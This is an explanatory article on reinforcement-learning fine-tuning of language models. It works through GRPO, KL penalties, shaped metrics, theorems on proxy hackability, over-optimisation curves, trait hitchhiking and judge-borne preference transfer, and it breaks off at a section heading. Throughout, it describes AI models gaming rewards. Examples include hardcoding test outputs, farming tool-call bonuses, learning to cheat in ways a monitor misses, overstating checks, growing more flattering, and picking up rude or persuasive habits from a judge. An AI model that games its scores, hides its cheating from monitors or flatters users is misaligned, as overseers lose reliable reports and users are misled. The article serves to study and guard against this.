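# Do Reinforcement-Learning Fine-Tuning Gains on One Metric Carry Over to Broader Behaviour?

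## Policy-gradient fine-tuning, shaped metrics and what counts as broader behaviour

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning further trains a working model on its own attempts. The model produces an answer, a scoring rule assigns it a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. AI developers use the method to improve language models at mathematics, at programming, and at working as agents, which means carrying out a task over many steps with software tools. If the training works, the score goes up, but a higher score does not by itself show what else has changed.

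A model can be trained on unit tests, which run a program on a known input and compare the result with a known output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on this kind of training, gives the example of a function that should return the nth Fibonacci number. The reward is 1 if the function passes all three tests, at n = 0, 1 and 10, and 0 if it fails any. If the model passes more tests after training on thousands of such problems, its code may still be wrong, because a program that merely stored the three expected values would earn full reward. The higher pass rate also doesn't show whether the model does better on problems it never trained on, writes code that a programmer would call better, or has become worse at explaining things or at arithmetic. Nor does it show whether the model, when working through a whole project, leaves unrelated files alone and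 admits when it couldn't finish.

### One update, step by step

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action in the current situation. A language model is a policy in this sense, and *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) defines the action as the choice of the next token (a word or part of a word) and the situation, or state, as the prompt plus every token so far. The policy is usually written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, the probability of action *a* in state *s*, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters.

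A trajectory, written $\tau$, is everything the policy does in one attempt at a task, which may be a single reply to a question or, for an agent, a series of steps that includes every tool call. A reward is the number that the scoring rule assigns to a step or to a whole attempt, and the return is the sum of rewards from a given step onwards. Many textbook problems shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but language-model training usually doesn't, because the reward is for the whole reply. When the only reward comes at the end, the return is that reward, $R(\tau)$.

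Training tries to raise the average reward over the trajectories that the policy produces:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\right]$$

The awkward part is that nobody can differentiate a unit test. It returns a 1 or a 0 and no hint about which parameters to change. Policy-gradient methods get round this by differentiating the probability of the trajectory. That probability is a product: the policy's probability for each action, times the environment's probability for each response. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms then vanish from the derivative because they don't depend on $\theta$. What remains is

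$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

For each action, the update finds the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely, then moves the parameters along it in proportion to the advantage $A_t$, which is the return minus the average return the policy could expect from that state. A positive advantage makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The plain reward would also work as the weight, but subtracting the average makes the estimate far less noisy without changing its expected value.

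In each round of training, the trainer draws a batch of prompts, the policy generates attempts at each, the scorer grades them, and the algorithm turns the grades into advantages. The algorithm then updates the parameters by a small step, $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J(\theta)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. The updated policy generates new attempts, and the process repeats, often thousands of times. Researchers call this on-policy training because the model learns from outputs it has just produced.

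Algorithms differ mostly in how they estimate the advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard, trains a second network of about the policy's own size to predict the return. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network and compares each answer with the others to the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

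Here *G* is the number of answers in the group. Say the model writes eight programs for the Fibonacci problem and two pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The passing programs lie 0.75 above the mean and the six failing ones 0.25 below it, so the variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing program gets an advantage of +1.73, each failing one −0.58. (The division by eight follows the formula in *expo* (2026); software that divides by seven would arrive at +1.62 and −0.54.)

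The eight advantages add up to zero and depend only on score differences within the group. If all eight programs had failed, every advantage would be zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) concludes that a group with equal scores gives the model nothing to learn from, however many of its answers were wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts that the model almost never or almost always solves. A single pass among eight, for example, would have an advantage of +2.65. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits this division; in the worked example it would give advantages of +0.75 and −0.25.

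Side effects can arise because GRPO gives every token in an answer that answer's advantage. *FIPO* (2026) points out that this credit is the same whatever each step contributed to the outcome. The line that made the program correct gets +1.73, and so do the clumsy variable names and the overconfident closing remark. Much of this cancels out. A habit in all eight answers receives +1.73 twice and −0.58 six times, which sums to about zero. But a habit in both passing answers and only one failing answer receives a total of about +2.9, whether or not it had anything to do with passing. Over many prompts, the coincidental associations should average out, leaving the habits that really do go with high scores, some of which may be unwelcome.

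### Holding the policy near its starting point

Fine-tuning begins from a model with many abilities that the reward doesn't measure, so trainers usually add restraints. The GRPO objective has two:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

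The ratio $\rho_i$ compares the answer's probability under the current policy with its probability under the slightly older policy that generated it. Many implementations compute this ratio token by token. Once the ratio has moved past the limit $\varepsilon$ in the rewarded direction, the gradient for that answer becomes zero. This clipping limits how far a single batch can push the policy, but the policy can still drift a long way over many batches.

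The second restraint, the KL penalty, addresses the drift. KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. If the reference policy splits its probability evenly between two possible next words and the new policy splits it 60 to 40, the divergence is 0.02. At 90 to 10, it is 0.37. The divergence grows especially fast when the new policy puts substantial probability on outputs that the starting model almost never produced. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises divergence from the reference policy; *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04.

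There is an exact result about what this penalty would do in the ideal case. Lambert derives the policy that best trades average reward against KL divergence:

$$\frac{\pi_\star(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ just makes the probabilities add up to one. So the best policy is the old one with each answer reweighted by its reward. Let $\beta$ be 0.5 and let the starting model pass the tests a quarter of the time. Each passing program then becomes 2.8 times as likely as before, each failing one 0.39 times, and the pass rate goes from 25% to 71%. Now compare two passing programs, one that computes Fibonacci numbers and one that stores the three expected values. Their rewards are equal, so both become 2.8 times as likely, and the ratio between them stays exactly where it was. In this idealised setting the penalty preserves the starting model's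 preferences among equally rewarded answers, good or bad, and the reward does nothing to separate them.

The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so a training step that changes its answers about Fibonacci numbers may change its answers about anything. This sharing makes transfer possible, where transfer means any change in behaviour, good or bad, on something the reward did not score. Trainers compute the KL penalty only on the training prompts, so it does not directly protect behaviour on other prompts. According to Lambert, many recent runs on reasoning tasks switch the penalty off entirely.

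Supervised fine-tuning is the usual alternative to policy-gradient fine-tuning, and often the stage before it. The trainer supplies example answers, from people or from another model, and training raises the probability of each token in them. This resembles a policy gradient with every advantage fixed at one, so there is no negative signal, and with the supplied answers replacing samples from the current policy. A supervised example gives the model one answer to copy, whereas a reward leaves open how the model gets there. A model trained on a reward can therefore find good methods that nobody wrote down, but it can also find unintended shortcuts.

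### Where the score comes from

Most rewards come from three sources, of which human preference is the oldest in language-model work. People compare two answers to the same prompt, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains against its predictions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this pipeline for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, as supervised fine-tuning, then a reward model, then PPO with a KL penalty. The PPO stage uses the reward model's predictions in place of direct human judgments, and those predictions contain errors.

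Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) avoids estimating the reward when code can decide whether an answer is right, by running unit tests or matching a final number. The reward is exact, but only for what the program checks.

The remaining source is another language model that acts as judge, often using a list of criteria written for the particular prompt, called a rubric. Lambert's book gives a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. It mixes criteria that a program could nearly check (exactly five artefacts) with matters of taste (engaging language). Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but not very biased, while model judgements are consistent but biased. Model judgements are also much cheaper, at under a cent each compared with a dollar or more for a human one.

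Developers also combine code checks with a model's judgement. In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built artificial shops, banks and similar services for training agents. Code compares the database before and after the agent's work, and a judging model uses that comparison and the trajectory to reach a verdict. Wang and colleagues argue against using code alone because a timeout or a half-finished update can make good work look like failure, or bad work look like success.

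Here, "shaped metric" means the score that serves as reward, whatever its source. It is a number designed to stand for what is wanted or to guide learning towards it. The term comes from older reinforcement learning, where designers added extra rewards to help a learner through a long task. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) studied which additions leave the best policy unchanged. Agent training still uses such additions. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, plus 0.1 for each tool call up to a cap. Without the cap, a policy could collect reward by calling tools for no purpose. This would be a simple case of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

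Small additions to the reward can affect training more than their size suggests. Suppose a model gives eight correct answers to a prompt, four with one tool call and four with three, all under the cap. The rewards are 1.1 and 1.3, with a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so GRPO assigns advantages of −1 and +1. Because all eight answers are correct, correctness does not affect the advantages, and this prompt only trains the model to call more tools.

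A shaped metric needs to be paired with a metric that nobody is trying to raise. A guardrail metric is one that must not worsen by more than a stated amount, called the non-inferiority margin. The terms come from clinical trials and product testing. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) explains how Spotify uses them. An experiment might try to increase the minutes of music that people play, with podcast minutes as the guardrail in case listeners switch from podcasts to music. The guardrail test starts from the assumption that the measure has fallen by at least the margin, and the data have to rule this out. This is stricter than checking that there is no significant fall, because a small enough test will nearly always fail to detect one. For the coding model, the shaped metric is the pass rate, and a guardrail might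 be how often the model describes its own work accurately. Both comparisons also need a baseline model, such as the starting model or one given the same amount of computation without the change under test.

### Five levels at which to test a gain

"Broader behaviour" is too vague to test, so it helps to separate five levels, each a stricter test of a gain than higher reward in training.

| Level | What the tester changes | The model trained on unit tests |
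|---|---|---|
| New items of the same task | The problems only | Unseen programming problems with the same kind of tests |
| The same quality measured another way | The measuring instrument | Extra tests hidden from training, or programmers reading the code |
| Other tasks | The skill in question | Explaining code, solving equations, summarising a report |
| Whole trajectories | How much of the work counts | Every command and file change on the way to the passing test |
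| General conduct | The subject itself | Admitting unfinished work, stating fair confidence, refusing harmful requests |

A good result at one level doesn't guarantee a good result at the next. New test items can reveal overfitting, where a model has memorised its training problems and does poorly on fresh ones. Detecting what Lambert calls over-optimisation requires a different measure, because an over-optimised model does well even on fresh problems by the original measure, while the quality it was meant to represent stalls or declines. For example, a model that has learnt to write for the tests will pass new tests of the same design.

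Better code by every measure also does not imply better mathematics or better summaries. The label "out-of-domain" in research papers needs some care, because it can cover tasks close to the trained one. *DeepSeekMath* counts two English sets of mathematics problems, solved by written reasoning, as in-domain and every other benchmark as out-of-domain. The out-of-domain benchmarks therefore include mathematics questions in Chinese, and the same two English sets when the model may also write programs. These tasks differ somewhat from the trained one but are close to it, so a gain on them is weak evidence that the model will summarise a report better.

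An agent's skill at many separate tasks doesn't show how it behaves while doing them. Two agents can pass the same test, one by repairing the fault and the other after deleting a colleague's file and restoring most of it. A score based on the final state may not distinguish them, in which case GRPO would give every step of both trajectories the same credit. Conduct is even further removed from task skill. An agent can work tidily from start to finish and then overstate how thoroughly it checked the result, or give dangerous advice in a conversation unrelated to code.

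A failure at a lower level doesn't rule out changes at a higher one. Training still changes the parameters of a model that memorises its training problems and gains nothing on new ones, and this may also change its tone, confidence or willingness to refuse. A disappointing score on unseen problems is therefore no reason to skip the tests of conduct.

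## Choosing the metric: when a higher score implies better behaviour

Someone has to choose the score before there is a gain to test. Theorists treat the score as a proxy for a true reward, a number that would capture exactly what the developer wants. Nobody can compute the true reward for a language model, so developers train on a proxy instead. Theorists can still work out what must hold between the two for a gain on the proxy to be a gain on the true reward.

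### Bonuses that leave the goal unchanged

The oldest guarantee concerns the bonuses that Ng, Harada and Russell studied, and it applies only when the developer already has a reward worth maximising. For a safe bonus, the designer picks a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for how promising each state looks, and pays the agent at every step

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s$ is the state before the step, $s'$ the state after it and $\gamma$ the discount factor. With $\gamma = 1$, as is usual for language models, the agent earns any rise in potential and pays back any fall. Over a whole attempt the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves the potential of the last state minus that of the first. If every final state has a potential of zero, all attempts from the same start receive the same total bonus, so the ranking of policies can't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that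 no other form is safe in general: for any bonus outside it, there is some task whose best policy the bonus changes.

Suppose a coding agent earns 1 for repairing a program, and its designer adds 0.1 whenever a failing test starts to pass. Repairing a program with three failing tests earns 1.3, but an agent that breaks and repairs the same test twenty times without finishing earns 2.0. The potential-based version sets $\Phi$ to 0.1 times the number of passing tests. Breaking a test now subtracts 0.1 and repairing it adds 0.1, so the loop earns nothing. The final step must also subtract the 0.3 added for three passing tests. Otherwise, the bonus gives partial credit for unfinished work.

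In current language-model training, GRPO usually scores whole attempts. A potential-based bonus then adds the same amount to every total in the group, which leaves the advantages unchanged. This kind of shaping can therefore help only an algorithm that assigns credit step by step. A bonus that does change GRPO's advantages, such as the 0.1 per tool call that Yu and colleagues used, changes what the training rewards.

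### When a proxy can never mislead

Most metrics are not a perfect reward plus a bonus. They leave things out. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when that is harmless. In their definition, a proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are any two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

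Here $J$ is the average total reward. Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the score but makes behaviour worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and switching to a policy with a higher score never makes behaviour worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less. A score that counts only the attic is hackable because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2.

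Even the safe score can mislead once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else averages a score of 0.5 and is worth 0.5. One that cleans the attic 40% of the time and the kitchen every time scores only 0.4 but is worth 1.4. Skalse and colleagues proved that over all stochastic policies, which may choose actions by chance, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. This is because average reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If two such sums rank policies differently and neither is constant, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other, and stochastic policies can be changed by arbitrarily small amounts.

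Language models are stochastic policies, so practically every usable metric is hackable in this sense. The theorem shows that a higher score can come with worse behaviour, but it doesn't establish that training will lead there, and Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built imperfect proxies by hand in nine settings and saw reward hacking in five. An imperfect metric often works, at least for a while, so a developer needs to know how far they can optimise it before behaviour gets worse.

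### A guarantee that weakens with distance

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their definition of a proxy on how people choose metrics. A designer has some ordinary range of behaviour in mind and picks a number that tracks quality within it. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable stand-in for short commutes as long as cars behave much as human drivers do. They therefore define a proxy as a score that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions of a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. The proxy is hackable if maximising it leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. This standard for being unhackable is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, and a method can hope to meet it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), for instance, proves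 that its corrected rewards do.

The definition leads to a lower bound on the true gain:

$$\frac{J(\pi, R) - J(\pi_0, R)}{\sigma_R} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{r}\left[\frac{J(\pi, \tilde{R}) - J(\pi_0, \tilde{R})}{\sigma_{\tilde{R}}} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\,\right]$$

The left side is the gain in the true reward $R$ when training moves the base policy $\pi_0$ to a new policy $\pi$, measured in standard deviations under the base policy. The first term in the brackets is the gain in the proxy $\tilde{R}$, measured the same way. The correlation between the two rewards under the base policy is $r$. The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, measures how far behaviour has moved:

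$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)} - 1$$

where $\mu(s,a)$, the occupancy measure, is the share of its time that a policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$.

The bound follows from splitting the proxy into a part that moves with the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. The remainder has a relative size of $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$. Either part can raise the score, but the remainder can contribute at most its size times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Any gain beyond that maximum must come from the part that moves with the true reward. The maximum grows as the policy moves further from its starting point, until the remainder could account for the entire gain.

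The Fibonacci programs make this concrete. Say that the starting model writes a correct program 50% of the time, a failing one 49% of the time, and in the remaining 1% a program that merely stores the expected values. Passing the tests then has a correlation of 0.98 with being correct, which looks excellent. Two training runs could both bring the pass rate to 100%:

| | Starting model | Every program correct | Every program stores the values |
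|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Programs that are correct | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0 | 1 | 99 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.7 | 4.6 |
| Correct programs guaranteed by the bound | – | 90% | none |

Both runs have the same pass rate, but the distance differs because making a behaviour universal is a much bigger change when it starts at 1% than when it starts at 50%. The example also shows why a high correlation is weak evidence by itself: it describes the starting model's behaviour, which training changes.

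Laidlaw and colleagues use the result to argue for a different restraint in training. The usual KL penalty compares the probabilities of individual actions, so it can fail to detect when one changed action takes an agent into situations the base policy never met. They instead penalised the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures, and tested this in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood-glucose control, and in training a language model on human preferences. Penalties on occupancy measures achieved a higher true reward in every setting, and penalties on action probabilities were hard to tune in some.

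For a real language model, the bound is more useful as a guide than as a calculation. It needs a correlation with a true reward that people can only estimate from a sample. It also becomes vacuous for long texts. If each token's distribution moves by a chi-squared divergence of 0.05, independently of the others, the divergence over a 200-token answer is about 17,000.

### The over-optimisation curve

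Two years before *Correlated Proxies*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton had measured the same decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human grading at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model stand in for the human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, optimised policies against the smaller models, and checked the results with the large one. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The large model's score then followed one of two simple curves:

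$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$, fitted separately for each method, set how fast quality improves and how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. The second curve is for best-of-*n* sampling, which involves no training. The model writes *n* answers, and the one the proxy scores highest is kept. Both curves rise, peak and fall, while the proxy score keeps rising. Best-of-*n* peaks at half the distance at which its gain returns to zero, and reinforcement learning at about 37% of that distance on its own curve. Larger reward models did better. In this set-up, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier.

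The bound in *Correlated Proxies* offers one explanation for the bend. A mediocre metric can be good enough for choosing among a few answers but unsafe for choosing among many. Suppose the scores of answers to a prompt follow a bell curve. Picking the highest-scoring of 4 answers is guaranteed to improve true quality on average if the score's correlation with true quality is above 0.42. The same guarantee requires a correlation above 0.76 when picking from 16 answers and above 0.91 when picking from 64.

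The exact curve is now mostly of historical interest, because it describes learned reward models from one period that were trained to match another model's scores. The decline is also not always gradual. Skalse and colleagues point to earlier experiments, in Atari games and other settings, where the true reward rose with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed. A developer who sees quality still rising therefore can't count on a gradual decline to warn them.

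With rewards that a program can check, the peak may come after much more optimisation. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of reinforcement learning with over 100 million attempts at tasks, during which scores across the company's evaluation suite kept improving with no sign of a plateau. This is good evidence that capability gains can survive a great deal of optimisation, but it provides little evidence about qualities that neither the reward nor the suite measures. Checkable rewards also have gaps, and patching the visible ones may not be enough. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), models penalised only for cheating that a monitor could detect learnt to cheat in ways it couldn't.

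### Traits that rise with the score

Training on a proxy score also changes traits other than the quality it stands for, including some that nobody considered when choosing the score, such as length, tone or flattery. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give an exact account of how this happens. Let $s$ be a trait score for each output, for example 1 if the output contains flattery and 0 if it doesn't. Let $\omega$ be the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average trait level after the update is the old policy's average of $\omega s$, and $\omega$ itself averages 1, so the change in the trait level is

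$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Biologists call this the Price equation and use it to describe how natural selection changes a trait's average in a population. (A second term covers traits whose score for the same output can change, such as a pattern in the network's internal activity.) For its average to rise, a trait only has to turn up more often in the outputs that training makes more likely, as with the habits in the eight Fibonacci programs.

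Suppose that 20% of an agent's trajectories end with a confident closing remark. Those trajectories succeed 70% of the time and the others 50%, perhaps because the agent is more confident on easy problems. Success earns 1 and failure 0. Now reweight every trajectory by exp(reward), which is what the ideal KL-penalised policy does when the penalty coefficient is 1. A success gets a weight of 2.72 and a failure a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.7 × 2.72 + 0.3 = 2.20 for trajectories with the remark and 0.5 × 2.72 + 0.5 = 1.86 for the rest, so the remark's new share is

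$$\frac{0.2 \times 2.20}{0.2 \times 2.20 + 0.8 \times 1.86} \approx 0.23$$

As the success rate rises from 54% to 76%, the share of trajectories containing the remark rises from 20% to 23%, although the remark itself brought no reward. A trait's initial frequency matters as much as the gap in success. With the same gap, a remark in 1% of trajectories would rise only to about 1.2%. However strong the reweighting, the first remark's share can't exceed 26%, its share among successful trajectories.

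Real networks can exceed such ceilings, as Soubki and colleagues' main experiment shows. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on four-option arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded only correctness. The suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. After 100 updates, the models whose suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The models trained with less reliable suggestions, or none, hardly reacted to the wrong ones. This fits the incentives, since a suggestion that is right a quarter of the time is no better than a random guess among four options.

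Training never rewarded following a wrong suggestion. If it had reweighted the answers to each question separately, that behaviour would have become rarer. But the model uses the same parameters for every question, so a habit that earned reward on some questions spread to the others.

The sum of the estimated covariances came within 0.033 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 means that the suggestion always determines the answer. Because the equation is true by algebra, this agreement shows only that a developer can estimate the covariances from a practical number of samples. The estimate is also available only after the update, since $\omega$ compares the models before and after it.

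A second experiment comes closer to forecasting what training will change. Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a two-billion-parameter model while it trained on school mathematics problems. Features that correlated with correct answers before training generally became more active, those that correlated with wrong answers generally became less active, and unrelated features changed little. The initial correlation predicted the direction of change but not its size. Most of the change happened within three to five updates, while accuracy kept improving for longer. If unwanted traits in larger models develop as early, stopping a run at the peak of the over-optimisation curve will be too late to avoid them.

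Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, investigates what causes such changes. It introduces trait selection decomposition, a formal framework that quantifies the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it across several models and training pipelines. A developer who tracks only the total can see that flattery is growing. With a breakdown by pressure, they could also see which part of the training to change, instead of training against the symptom. Work on this subject has so far relied mostly on qualitative argument, including on whether varied training favours reward-seeking, a question *Physics of RL* explores in a toy model.

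Selection is also limited because training can only amplify behaviour that succeeds during training. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), agents in small artificial worlds had to learn to switch actions after their own failures, against a habit from earlier training. When too few groups of attempts were successful, reinforcement learning strengthened the habit. When the number of successful groups passed a threshold, the agents discovered the switch and applied it across different rules. The same metric can therefore entrench an old habit or teach a new skill, depending on the model being trained.

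### Traits that pass through a judge's scores

When the scorer is a language model, its quirks can become part of the metric. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested this in a minimal setup. Student models with one to two billion parameters wrote lists of numbers or invented words. The judge was a copy of the student's base model that had been instructed or fine-tuned to favour one animal. It scored each list by the probability it assigned to that list. The lists could not contain the animals' names, and the student received only the scores from the judge. Each run was paired with another that had the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that favoured a different animal, so that the difference between the two would isolate the effect of the judge's preference.

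Of the 48 combinations of student, judge type, list type and animal pair, two failed a validity check. In 17 of the other 46, the student's preference moved towards its judge's animal by a statistically reliable amount after 80 updates. The effects were small. In Kim and Choi's illustration of scale, the relative probability of the two animals' names differs by 7% between the twins. In one of the clearer cases, sloths against lemurs, the difference was about 18%, and even there the animal the student chose when asked hardly changed.

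The scores carried the preference through surface patterns. Judges gave higher marks to invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and each animal came with a slight bias towards larger or smaller numbers. This moved the student only if the lists that the judge favoured were also the ones that, once reinforced, pushed the student towards that animal, a covariance much like the one in the Price equation. When Kim and Choi removed only the difference between the twins' rewards, the transfer disappeared.

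The failures fit this account. In 28 of the valid combinations, transfer met neither the main statistical criterion nor a slightly weaker one, though a small effect may have gone undetected. Two estimates for elephants against tigers were in the wrong direction. Judges from the other student's model family also had the preference and changed the policy, but they favoured different lists, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer from them. A preference for an animal is harmless, but the results are more worrying for judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers, because some of those dispositions transferred to the students' answers. Measurements taken before training helped to predict where this happened.

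### Questions to ask before training

To check how closely the score follows quality, a developer can have people carefully grade a few hundred of the starting model's own answers, then compute the correlation between grades and scores. The correlation should be among answers to the same prompt. Across prompts, a score can look accurate just because easy problems bring both high scores and good answers, and GRPO never uses differences between prompts.

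Average answers are a poor guide to where training will end up, so the next step is to examine the highest-scoring ones. Best-of-*n* sampling can preview the effect of training with little compute. An evaluator draws 64 answers to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest score, and has someone read it. If these answers are worse than typical ones, or good in some odd way, training on the metric will probably produce more like them. For bonuses, it is worth checking by hand whether an agent could collect one repeatedly by undoing and redoing its work.

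Before training, it also helps to check what else high-scoring answers have in common. Length, flattery, certainty and the number of tool calls are all easy to count. Any trait that differs between high- and low-scoring answers may grow during training and needs watching. OpenAI already does something similar for misconduct. *How we measure alignment* reports that the company tracks flags for misaligned behaviour across the steps of reinforcement learning. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for an unwanted trait from the reward, but the penalty is itself a proxy, with the weakness that Ward and colleagues found.

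The starting model must sometimes do what the metric is supposed to encourage. If none of several dozen attempts at a typical problem succeeds, training will have no good behaviour to reinforce, and the developer will first need easier problems or some supervised examples.

A model used as a judge should itself be tested. Using a judge from a different model family than the policy may block the kind of transfer that Kim and Choi found, although their evidence comes from small models. How a judge applies a rule may also depend on which other rules accompany it. *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem et al., 2026) describes a chatbot's answer that called melatonin generally safe for a ten-year-old and advised trying it for a few weeks, without suggesting a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule against regulated advice when given only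 that rule, but found no violation when given the full rulebook containing it. All the judges tested became less consistent as the rulebook grew, nearly always by becoming more lenient. A developer who adds criteria to a rubric should therefore check whether the judge still enforces the existing ones. Clearer rules and further training of the judge improved consistency, but instructions to reason in a structured way did not reliably improve it.

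## Confirming the gain on the trained metric

An evaluator has to establish that a rise in the trained score is real before asking how far it spreads. Most published evidence on this comes from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, and from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which university groups can afford to train. Many of these models belong to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, released in 2024. The exact numbers may not hold for today's much larger models, but the same errors can distort a test of any model.

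### How far a score moves by chance

Because a language model samples its answers, its score on the same test varies from run to run. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) measured this variation. One of its tests, AIME 2024, is an American school competition with only 30 problems, so each extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. A 1.5-billion-parameter model called R1-Distill averaged 28.7% over ten runs, each with a different random seed (the number that starts the random draws), and the standard deviation was 4.8 points. With that much variation, if someone ran the model twice without training it in between, the second score would be at least 7 points higher about 15% of the time.

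Running each model ten times reduces the typical error in the difference from 6.8 points to 2.1, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for tests this small. More runs can't correct for the choice of questions, because the 30 problems are a small sample of those the exam could have set. At this score, that adds an error of roughly 7 points to any estimate of the model's general skill. Testing both models on the same problems cancels part of this error.

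Scores also vary by chance between training runs. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, trained the same model three times with GRPO, changing only the seed. The three versions scored 24.3%, 25.1% and 26.0% on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. If two training methods differ by a point or two after one run each, the seed may account for the whole difference.

Test settings can matter as much as the seed. Hochlehnert and colleagues moved scores by up to 15 points by changing the temperature, which sets how random the draws are. Running the same model on a different computing cluster changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how different hardware rounds numbers slightly differently, which can change an early token and therefore the rest of the reasoning. These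 effects do little harm when both models run under the same conditions, but they make it risky to compare a new model's score with a number copied from someone else's paper.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under standardised conditions. The reported gains for the three Open-RS models, which were made from R1-Distill by reinforcement learning, were 10 to 15 points on several tests. On AIME 2024, the three models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% in the retest, results that are hard to distinguish from R1-Distill's 28.7%. DeepScaleR, made from the same model, scored 37.0% on AIME 2024, and on AIME 2025 it scored 30.3% against R1-Distill's 22.3%. Some of the reported gains were therefore real, but readers could not tell which ones from the original papers.

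### Baselines that are too low

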